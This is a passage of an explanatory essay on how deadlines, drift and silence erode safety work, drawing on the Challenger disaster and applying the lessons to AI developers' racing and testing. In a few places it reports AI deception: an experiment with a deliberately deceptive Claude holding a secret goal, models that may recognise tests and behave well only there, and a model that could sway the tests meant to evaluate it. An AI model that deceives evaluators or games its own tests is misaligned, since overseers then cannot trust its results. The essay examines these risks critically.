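*Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a large attempt to replicate a study in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more. That finding is roughly the opposite of what the seminary study might lead one to expect. In the replication, about 65% of participants didn't keep to the time limits, and the original result reappeared only when the researchers left those people out. Deciding in a few seconds is different from being late for an appointment, so this doesn't refute Darley and Batson, but it does suggest that time pressure has no single effect on how decently people behave.

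The students' accounts afterwards may be more useful here than the percentages. Almost all the hurried ones recalled the man as possibly needing help, but some hadn't worked this out while they were near him. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because the assistant was relying on them, and attribute their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". The product lead in the invented meeting, whose team has given up its weekends to meet a date, is in a similar position. However, Darley and Batson's explanation is an interpretation of interviews, and the experiment didn't test it.

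Darley and Batson's experiment suggests that a deadline can matter more than people expect. Even learning about the study seems to do little to change those expectations. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, had people read about it and then predict behaviour in similar situations, and found that the readers generalised from it only weakly. The experiment can't establish the broader conclusion that philosophers known as situationists have drawn from it, that circumstances govern conduct much more than character does. Croom (2014) examines that conclusion critically in *Vindicating virtue*. Darley and Batson measured different kinds of religious belief, which didn't predict who would stop, but they didn't measure kindness or courage.

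### The Challenger launch decision

A student in an alley has seconds to decide and nobody to consult, but NASA, the American space agency, had years of data on its space shuttle and several layers of review. It still launched the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. A company called Morton Thiokol built the boosters from steel cases stacked on top of one another. Two rubber rings, known as O-rings, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, and the second was there in case the first failed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The Presidential Commission found that the trouble with these joints went back more than eight years:

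| Date | What engineers found | How the organisations responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed | Thiokol doubted that this mattered much. Marshall engineers objected in writing, but the O-ring design stayed the same |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a main O-ring on the shuttle's second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
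| 1982 | The second O-ring stopped working as a backup once the joint had opened | Marshall reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and flights continued |
| 1985 | Gas had got past a main O-ring and eroded the backup in another joint | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row |

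The original design didn't allow for any damage to the O-rings, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch them. When it did, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Thiokol's stated position was that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable".

The shuttle's record made this easier to believe than it should have been. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, and the first 24 had all returned safely. But even if the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 4% per flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24). NASA could use the record to rule out a very dangerous shuttle, but not to conclude that the shuttle was safe, and could infer even less from it about launching in colder weather than on any previous flight.

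On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning. Thiokol engineers met in Utah, decided this was far outside their experience, and asked for a telephone conference with NASA. On the first call, which began at 5:45 p.m., a Marshall manager named Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and thought the shuttle programme's senior managers should know. His colleague Stanley Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later told the Presidential Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

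During the main call, which began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest flight so far. The engineers argued, sensibly, that cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and that the most soot had got past the seal on the coldest flight. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and the engineers couldn't say at what temperature the joint would fail. NASA officials later said they hadn't accepted the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

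The data linked cold to seal damage more strongly than anybody on the call realised. The charts left out most of the flights without damage. After the accident, investigators compared the flights with and without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had seal damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare their case, and with more time, someone might have made that comparison.

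Mulloy objected to the new temperature limit and asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. NASA was one of Thiokol's major customers. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol's managers came back on the line to recommend launching.

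Lund later testified that he was used to having to prove to NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that on this night he seemed to have to prove that it wasn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Who has to prove their case matters only when the evidence is ambiguous. Then a rule of "launch only if we can show it's safe" means waiting, while "delay only if we can show it's dangerous" means launching. The engineers' evidence was good enough to stop a launch under the first rule but not under the second. Nobody on the call seems to have announced a change of rule. The change came from treating the schedule as settled and expecting the engineers to justify their objection.

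The Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The officials in charge of the launch also did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

### Obeying the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years, and her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* appeared on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. Many later accounts by safety specialists draw on it, including Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to stay on schedule, and the six waivers looked like good evidence of this. But she learned that waivers were a regular NASA procedure for recording exceptions and the reasons for them. The staff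 had mostly followed the rules.

She found that decisions about the joint went through the same cycle again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk might have increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence and ran more tests.
4. They formally accepted the risk, with a technical argument for why the damage would stay within limits.
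5. The shuttle flew and came back, and its safe return became evidence in the next review.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no visible harm. Each acceptance went only slightly further than the last, and someone who joined the project in 1985 would have learned the limits then in use as the ordinary engineering standard.

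Normalisation differs from misconduct in what people think they are doing. People who commit misconduct know they are breaking a rule and usually try to hide it. At NASA and Thiokol, people discussed the erosion in meetings, wrote it down and signed their names. They had moved away from the original standard but were following the one their group had come to use. More honest staff wouldn't have prevented this, because honest people can take each of those steps.

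The Presidential Commission partly supports this picture. It reports that the Challenger reviews followed the prescribed order. Yet the O-rings appeared neither in the certificate of flight readiness nor in the several inches of paper from the later reviews. Vaughan's explanation is that people at each level of a large organisation condense what they know for the level above, and a problem they have already accepted is an obvious thing to leave out.

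### Did the managers gamble?

A less charitable reading is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and took a chance. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. He also rejected the idea that a ring eroded a third of the way through still had a safety margin. The ring wasn't supposed to erode, so he saw the erosion as a sign that nobody fully understood the joint.

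A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. A Marshall memo warned as early as January 1978 that a leak could lead to "catastrophic failure". Mulloy had placed the constraint on launches himself, so he knew what he was waiving. He testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring concerns, but the Presidential Commission found it disturbing that the record for Challenger's launch didn't mention them. According to the Los Angeles Times, William Lucas, the head of Marshall, said the "reporting chain" didn't require him to pass on Thiokol's worries, although the Commission's chairman thought he had had ample opportunity to do so.

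But if this was a deliberate gamble, it was a very bad one, because a delay would have been embarrassing, while losing a crew would stop the whole programme and end careers. The Commission itself says that testimony and correspondence indicate that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers considered the erosion critical. They believed there was plenty of margin as long as the joint passed a leak test. The correspondence supports Vaughan's account, and because it was written before the disaster, it is harder to dismiss than later testimony, which is often self-serving.

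"Should have known" is a different accusation from "had known" because it alleges negligence. Negligence is compatible with normalisation, which may be one of the main ways competent people become negligent. The evidence that managers knowingly bet the crew's lives is much weaker than the evidence that they had stopped asking a question they should have kept asking.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off and damaged its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and staff had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA had changed managers and reformed its procedures since the first accident, so it's hard to blame both on a few reckless individuals.

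Still, both cases were chosen because they ended badly. Every organisation that runs complicated machinery accepts some anomalies, and it is usually right to. To measure how dangerous this is, researchers would also have to count the accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone, and almost nobody records those. Experiments avoid part of this problem. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people judged a manager whose project had narrowly escaped failure about as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded. Learning about earlier near misses also made people more willing to choose a risky option.

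### Rasmussen's boundaries

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the work costs so much that the organisation fails financially. Past the second, it takes more effort than the staff can keep up, and past the third, accidents happen.

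Managers push work away from the financial boundary by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers push it away from the effort boundary by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures are constant and tend to move the work towards the third boundary. People always make small changes to how they do a job, and they keep the ones that save time or money. No one has to choose to be less safe, which is the biggest difference from the race models, where each team deliberately sets its safety level.

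People usually notice quickly when they run out of money or time. It is much harder to notice when work is becoming unsafe, especially in organisations with several layers of protection. Suppose a product has to pass three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of dangerous faults. One fault in a thousand gets through. If the team responsible for the first check gradually lets it slip until it catches nothing, one in a hundred gets through, which is ten times as many. But if dangerous faults are rare, years may pass before anyone notices the difference. During that time the team saves money and appears to have done no harm. Another team may be cutting back its own check too, because each team knows there are two others.

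Rasmussen had real disasters in mind, including the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. He thought everyday efforts to be productive had made such accidents likely, so that if one mistake hadn't set them off, another probably would have. He was therefore sceptical of simply telling people to be careful, which works only as long as someone keeps telling them. He also expected people to use up an extra safety margin if they couldn't see where the real boundary was.

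The model is useful for thinking about drift, but it's hard to test. Rasmussen drew the boundaries without measuring them, and an organisation usually learns where the third boundary was by crossing it. The model doesn't predict how fast work will drift, or whether inspections and professional pride will be enough to hold it back. Commercial flying has become much safer over several decades despite intense pressure on costs, so drift isn't inevitable.

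### Why people keep quiet

Drift is harder to stop because the people who notice it don't always say so. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 of them (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Many also expected that speaking up would make no difference. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, and a single occasion in a whole career was enough to count. But keeping quiet is evidently common among people with no special reason to be afraid.

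Some of the silence comes from unstated rules. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified several beliefs that employees pick up about when it is safe to speak. For example, employees think they need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem, and that they shouldn't go over their boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. These rules are reasonable in most situations, but they work badly when a danger is poorly understood, because solid data may not arrive until after an accident.

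Silence only partly explains the Challenger disaster. Boisjoly and his colleagues objected repeatedly and to the right people, but managers didn't pass the warning on. Reinartz and Lucas may not have felt silenced, because by their account they were dealing with the matter at the proper level. A warning can therefore fail to reach a chief executive who would gladly listen, even when a company's engineers speak up.

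When people stay silent about problems, an organisation's records also become harder to interpret. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Edmondson found that the units with better leadership had more recorded drug errors. Her explanation was that nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. A fall in incident reports could therefore mean that the work has become safer or that people have stopped reporting problems.

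### When the findings apply to AI developers

None of this research was about AI, and a comparison with NASA is only as good as the conditions the two cases share.

Normalisation requires repeated near misses, in which a sign of danger appears but no visible harm follows. The odd result in the invented meeting could become one. If the company's next two models also seem to notice when they are being tested, and nothing bad follows their release, somebody can reasonably say that this is just how models behave. But if the first model able to cause a catastrophe does so without any warning, people will have had no near misses to get used to. Vaughan's cycle would not apply then, though the findings about hurry and silence still could. A series of harmless results can also mislead if each new model is much more capable than the last, just as safe flights in warm weather were a poor guide to launching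 on a freezing morning.

For a deadline to distort the decision, the evidence also has to be ambiguous, since even a hurried company will probably stop for an obvious danger. Test results for AI models are often ambiguous, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. A developer therefore needs to decide, preferably before it sets a launch date, whether someone must prove the model safe or prove it dangerous. If the head of safety must prove it dangerous and four weeks of testing have been inconclusive, the company will almost always launch once a rival makes an announcement.

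Schedule pressure is the most plausible of these conditions, and AI companies have reportedly shortened their tests. But a shorter test isn't evidence of drift by itself, because a company may have become faster at testing. The company has drifted if it now accepts results that would have stopped an earlier release.

It is hard to check whether AI developers' standards are slipping, because they often lack clear criteria for failure. At NASA, an outsider could compare the burnt O-rings with a design in which no gas was supposed to reach them. AI developers have no comparable specification for how a language model should behave when it suspects it is being tested. Without one, standards could slip faster than they did at NASA, because people can't easily notice that they have moved away from a standard they never wrote down. Critics can also more easily see slipping standards in every decision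 they dislike. AI developers do have a clear advantage, because they can repeat most tests thousands of times at little cost, whereas NASA learned about its joints a few flights at a time.

Another difference is that people at frontier AI companies openly discuss the possibility of catastrophe, which should make the danger harder to overlook. But the engineers at Marshall had used the word "catastrophic" in 1978, and NASA had recorded in its list of critical parts that a failed joint could kill the crew. Agreeing that a technology is dangerous doesn't commit anyone to a view about a particular launch. An employee risks very little by saying over lunch that AI might end in disaster, but needs more courage to say that Thursday's release should wait four weeks because of one odd result when the sales staff have already told the customers.

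## Why do people who fear the technology keep building it?

Some people at frontier AI companies think their own technology could kill everyone, and they keep working on it. For many of them, money and interesting problems are surely part of the reason. But the reason they give in public is usually an ethical one, that if they stopped, someone less careful would do the same work. This is the replaceability argument. As a case for staying at the front of the field, it goes:

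1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
3. Only developers at the frontier have much influence over how the technology turns out.
4. So we should stay at the frontier.

In the race models, a developer cuts safety because losing would be bad for it, whereas someone who accepts the replaceability argument thinks losing would be bad for everyone. Keeping up with rivals then feels like a duty, which a conscientious person may find harder to resist than a sales target.

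### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the company most closely associated with the argument. Its founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. They also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In 2023, a Vox reporter watched Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger plan an experiment with a deliberately deceptive Claude. The model would have a public goal of being helpful and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and the researchers would test whether standard safety training removed the secret goal. Co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that a naive deception might disappear just because it was inefficient.

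To study deception that persists, researchers need a model that is good at deceiving. This is a decent reason for them to work with powerful models. It is a weaker reason for their employer to own or sell the most powerful ones, although the sales pay for the computers.

The rest of Anthropic's case is about influence. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach summarises it as the view that if a careful company isn't competitive, less careful developers will set the frontier. A competitive company can hire the best safety researchers, speak to governments with authority, and encourage rivals to copy its precautions by showing that they work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top".

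Amodei's favourite example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He has written that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* reports that he described the same habit in a 2024 interview and said the other company gets sick of it after about five such letters. This could plausibly influence a rival, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an incentive to believe it works.

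In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and encouraging rivals to join both. He thinks the gains in safety don't justify encouraging the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can lead a race to the top on safety from second place in capabilities. If so, the need for influence is a reason to stay close to the frontier, but not to push it forward.

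### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a franker defence in November 2025, when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might well cause this or play an important part in it.

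Carlsmith doesn't think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, or that medical and economic benefits justify the present risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that someone else might do so anyway. His case therefore depends on that argument much more than most people's would. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could still point to the diseases AI might cure if the argument failed.

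He nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He expects it to be unusually willing to do things that frontier developers are well placed to do, such as publishing research on how to make models safe, demonstrating frightening behaviour in its models, and supporting regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do instead. Some might work at other AI companies, while others might advise governments or campaign to slow AI down.

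Carlsmith also separates the question of whether Anthropic does good from whether he should work there. A safety researcher might reduce the danger from a company that ought not to exist. So he can consistently believe that a wiser world would forbid any company from building superintelligence, that Anthropic shouldn't shut down on its own in the actual world, and that his job would be worth doing even if he were wrong about Anthropic.

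One objection is that Anthropic should stop, since it wants every developer to stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers seem determined to continue regardless of what others do, so they wouldn't be following the same policy. That is a good answer when a rival would continue regardless, but a bad one when the rival is racing because it expects Anthropic to race, as in an assurance game.

Carlsmith is least confident about what Anthropic would do if restraint became very expensive. He is wary of any argument for the company that depends on it accepting crippling commercial losses. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

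### When does taking part reduce the risk?

Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the company that would replace it would have a 20% chance. If only the leading developer's AI matters and the careful developer is sure to lead, its taking part halves the risk.

But another strong competitor may speed up the race and leave everybody less time for safety work. If that adds 4 percentage points of risk, the total is 14%, and taking part still helps. If it adds 12, the total is 22%, and the careful developer has made the world more dangerous despite being twice as safe as its replacement. Taking part helps only if it adds less than 10 points, the gap between the two companies' risks.

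But a developer usually can't be sure of leading. If its chance of leading is 30%, taking part saves only 3 points (0.3 × 10), before counting any effect on the rival.

| What the careful developer does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% |
| Takes part and is sure to lead | 10% |
| Takes part with a 30% chance of leading | 17% |
| The same, and its example cuts the rival's risk to 16% | 14.2% |
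| The same again, but the faster race adds 8 points | 22.2% |

In the fourth row, the effect on the rival accounts for 2.8 points, almost as much as the chance of leading. Amodei's stories about recruits therefore matter a good deal for a company that will probably not lead.

Taking part looks much worse if either company's AI could cause a disaster regardless of who leads. If the risks are independent, with 10% from the careful developer and 20% from its rival, the chance of at least one disaster is 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). The careful developer would then add 8 percentage points to the total risk by building its system, even if doing so didn't speed up the race.

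The answer also depends on how dangerous the replacement is. If its risk is 12% instead of 20%, a developer that is sure to lead lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and one with a 30% chance of leading lowers it by 0.6. A developer that overestimates its rivals' recklessness will overestimate how much it reduces the risk by staying in the race.

Rival developers can each believe they are the safest. If five believe this, at least four are wrong. If two developers each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, at least one is wrong. If both risks are actually 15%, the risk is the same whichever developer leads, yet both would accept a faster race to come first.

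Still, the argument works for any developer that is safer than whoever would gain from its absence, even if it isn't the safest of all. Suppose five developers have risks of 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%, each is equally likely to lead, and if one leaves, the other four split its chance of leading equally. The two safest reduce the overall risk by staying, and the two riskiest increase it. The middle one makes no difference, because the other four also average 18%. All five might feel equally sure of their own good judgement, so a company's confidence is poor evidence that it reduces the risk by staying.

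The founding of Anthropic shows how hard it is for rivals to agree on whose project is safer. Kevin Roose reported in The Atlantic that Amodei left OpenAI because he didn't trust its leaders, above all its chief executive, Sam Altman (summarised in 龙, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*). OpenAI's charter had a clause for this problem, which said that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. Amodei fought to protect the clause during talks about a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and Altman told him that Microsoft objected. Even with the clause in force, someone would have had to decide which project was safer, and each company could easily have chosen its own.

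It is also uncertain how much Anthropic has sped up AI development. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. That is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement, and nobody can test it.

Albergotti (2025) reports a different complaint in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. The commentator Liron Shapira thinks that people who worry about AI but build it anyway make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. In a debate with Shapira, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic is well positioned to work on the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. If Shapira is right, Anthropic could increase the danger even without causing any rival to launch sooner.

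### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he gave a different reason for each, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

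Only Coxon's account of Anthropic fits the social dynamics argument well. People who haven't grasped how bad the outcome could be are not acting against their own judgement, and they might not slow down even without rivals. So the two companies may need different remedies, even if they launch equally risky models.

Coxon's view of OpenAI probably doesn't fit everyone there. The Sunday before Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing towards self-improving AI risky and had supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules. He had also argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI. A developer who believes this has a reason to keep building even without a rival.

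Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science (research on preventing misalignment), publicly replied to Coxon: "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was also speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He thought more senior employees tended to be more worried.

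*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) mentions sceptics who see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt. Hubinger's reply is hard to read as marketing, because a company preparing to sell shares gains little when a senior researcher says it has no plan for controlling its future products. However, Hubinger and Marks both lead safety work, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues. Hubinger's confirmation that the fear was sincere also doesn't mean he agreed that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and he kept his job.

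### Zarkesh's letter

Coxon described a company whose staff distrust its rivals. Less than three months later, another former employee, Shaya Zarkesh, tried to explain how this distrust sustains itself. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which reached the press on 1 December, he wrote that he had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He had left about three months before the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

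He believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and his argument depends on this. If employees think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromising on safety or forgoing precautions to keep the company at the frontier. He was disturbed by how strong the case for a precaution had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

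Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later, he writes, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also mentions changes to the company's safety policies. The sequence resembles the small steps by which NASA came to accept O-ring damage. It could also be a reasonable response to new facts, since rivals were much further ahead by 2026 than anyone at a small start-up in 2021 could have counted on. The sequence alone can't show which explanation is right.

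A former employee gave The Washington Post a similar account. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the employee said many staff believe they are building AI to benefit all humanity and therefore think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power.

The most original part of the letter is about how this belief affects people's view of their rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. As Zarkesh puts it, "The more charitable Anthropic becomes" towards competitors, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds. In the numerical example, lowering the rival's risk from 20% to 12% removes four fifths of the benefit of taking part. That would be hard to accept for people who think of themselves as altruists, because it might mean that years of work they were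 proud of had done harm. He says he only recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning after he left.

Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text, on 22 November 2026. Developers guard these figures closely because they show how fast their models are improving. If companies shared the figures, they could use them in an agreement on pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier progress. Zarkesh calls the disclosure a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

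He also gives reasons to doubt his own reading. OpenAI may favour a limit based on pretraining loss out of self-interest, and loss is a very rough guide to danger, since later training and safeguards also affect what a model does. But critics could raise reasonable objections to almost any proposal, and he fears that even Anthropic may struggle to separate sound objections from competitive ones. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Amodei gave the disclosure a single sentence in an essay, which Zarkesh found dismissive. In the same report, Zarkesh recalls that he used to describe the company's culture as a kind of hive mind and admits that he had been too prejudiced against Altman.

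In an assurance game, each developer will be cautious only if it trusts the other to be cautious too. If a company dismisses every precaution its rival takes as a competitive manoeuvre, that trust can never grow, and the two will keep racing even though both would prefer caution. Too much trust is also dangerous, because some precautions really are manoeuvres. A fair reader would ask what the rival gives up by taking a precaution and whether outsiders can check it, and would apply the same standard to Anthropic's own announcements.

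Zarkesh praises his former colleagues at Anthropic for their safety research, their openness, their work with politicians and their efforts to make the risks widely known. He writes that the company has more recently brought in external evaluators, delayed pretraining its next frontier model and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. He calls these meaningful unilateral sacrifices. They are also evidence against the strongest version of his argument, since a company that always put its lead first would probably not have delayed its next model.

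He may be biased too. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, including employees of its rivals, and people who quit have a reason to believe they were right to. His claims that Anthropic sped up OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers are an insider's judgement, unsupported by measurements. Business Insider reported that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

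### What would stopping have changed?

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably argue that if the company had stopped building AI, its customers would probably have bought from OpenAI or Google, and many of its engineers would have found jobs there. The commercial race would have continued without a company that publishes safety research and lets outside evaluators examine its models. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has said that when it isn't clear whether a model is dangerous, the big question is what a pause would accomplish. Announcing one might lead other companies to stop and governments to regulate, or people might laugh and carry on.

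This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic should simply close, but Coxon and Zarkesh both say more than that. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good if it stops relying on a pessimistic view of its competitors. A company can stay in business, publish its research and lobby for regulation without treating first place as a moral duty.

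Unlike a company's closure, one researcher's resignation may barely slow the company's work, because the employer can usually find a replacement. But it can still draw attention. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. The replies from Hubinger and Marks probably made the warning more credible because both men still worked at Anthropic. It is much less clear whether any of this changed either company's plans.

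Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is a useful test because, if the replaceability argument is right, rivals would fill the gap. If their training and launch dates stay the same or move earlier, restraint by one developer achieves little by itself. If they slow down as well, at least some of them were racing because Anthropic was. One delay couldn't prove either point, since a rival might slow down because of a chip shortage or an accident of its own, but internal planning documents could show the reason.

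The same documents could show whether Anthropic's launches made rivals hurry. If a competitor cut a month of testing in the week after a Claude release, that would support the claim that Anthropic speeds up the race. To test the race to the top, researchers could compare how quickly rivals took up two groups of safety practices, those that Anthropic adopted first and those that it didn't. If both groups spread at the same rate, Amodei's letters from recruits probably matter less than he thinks.

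It is hard to show that a company is safer than the one that would replace it, because nobody can observe a company's chance of causing a catastrophe. Outside evaluators could at least run the same tests on each company's models without knowing who developed them. A developer could also write down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn its trust, and what it would give up if the rival did so. If the rival met those conditions and the developer then added new ones, the developer's staff would have good reason to suspect that they cared more about staying ahead than about who could be trusted to lead.

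## What is known about pressure on safety work inside AI companies?

If competition and deadlines make AI developers less careful, the effects should show up in their safety teams' ordinary work. Tests might get shorter, or tired staff might not recheck a strange result. The people involved can usually tell whether they were under pressure, but it is harder to tell whether the pressure changed what they did. The social dynamics argument requires both the pressure and its effect on behavior.

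Some kinds of evidence also deserve more trust than others. The strongest is a company's admission in its own documents, such as that it rushed a safety test, because the company gains little by admitting it. The next strongest is reporting in which several people describe the same event and the company replies. A named former employee has a reputation to lose but has usually seen only part of the company. An anonymous source may know more and speak more freely, but readers can't judge that person's position or motives.

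### A model that helped to test itself

Developers normally publish a system card with each new model, which describes what the model can do and how staff tested it. Anthropic (2026) included a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that ran its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems in a hurry. Anthropic pointed out that a misaligned model in this position could influence the tests meant to measure it.

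Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But the model may have helped maintain the tests meant to detect them, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. Anthropic also warned that if schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

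The passage is good evidence of time pressure on safety work, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence that the pressure changed what staff did, because Opus 4.6 is a capable programmer and they might have given it the same jobs with a month to spare. Anthropic doesn't say in the passage why the schedule was tight, so the cause could have been a rival's plans or Anthropic's own.

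The same system card describes a decision that depended heavily on judgement. Anthropic's rules required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had hoped to use benchmark scores to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do this, but the model had roughly reached the limits the company had set. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job with current tools or those expected soon.

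This looks a little like how NASA changed its limits for O-ring damage, though Anthropic publicly explained what it had done. Five days after the launch, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, one of the stricter standard's requirements. The benchmarks may simply have been too easy, but the opinions that replaced them came from people who worked for a company that was waiting to release the model.

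### Squeezed tests at OpenAI

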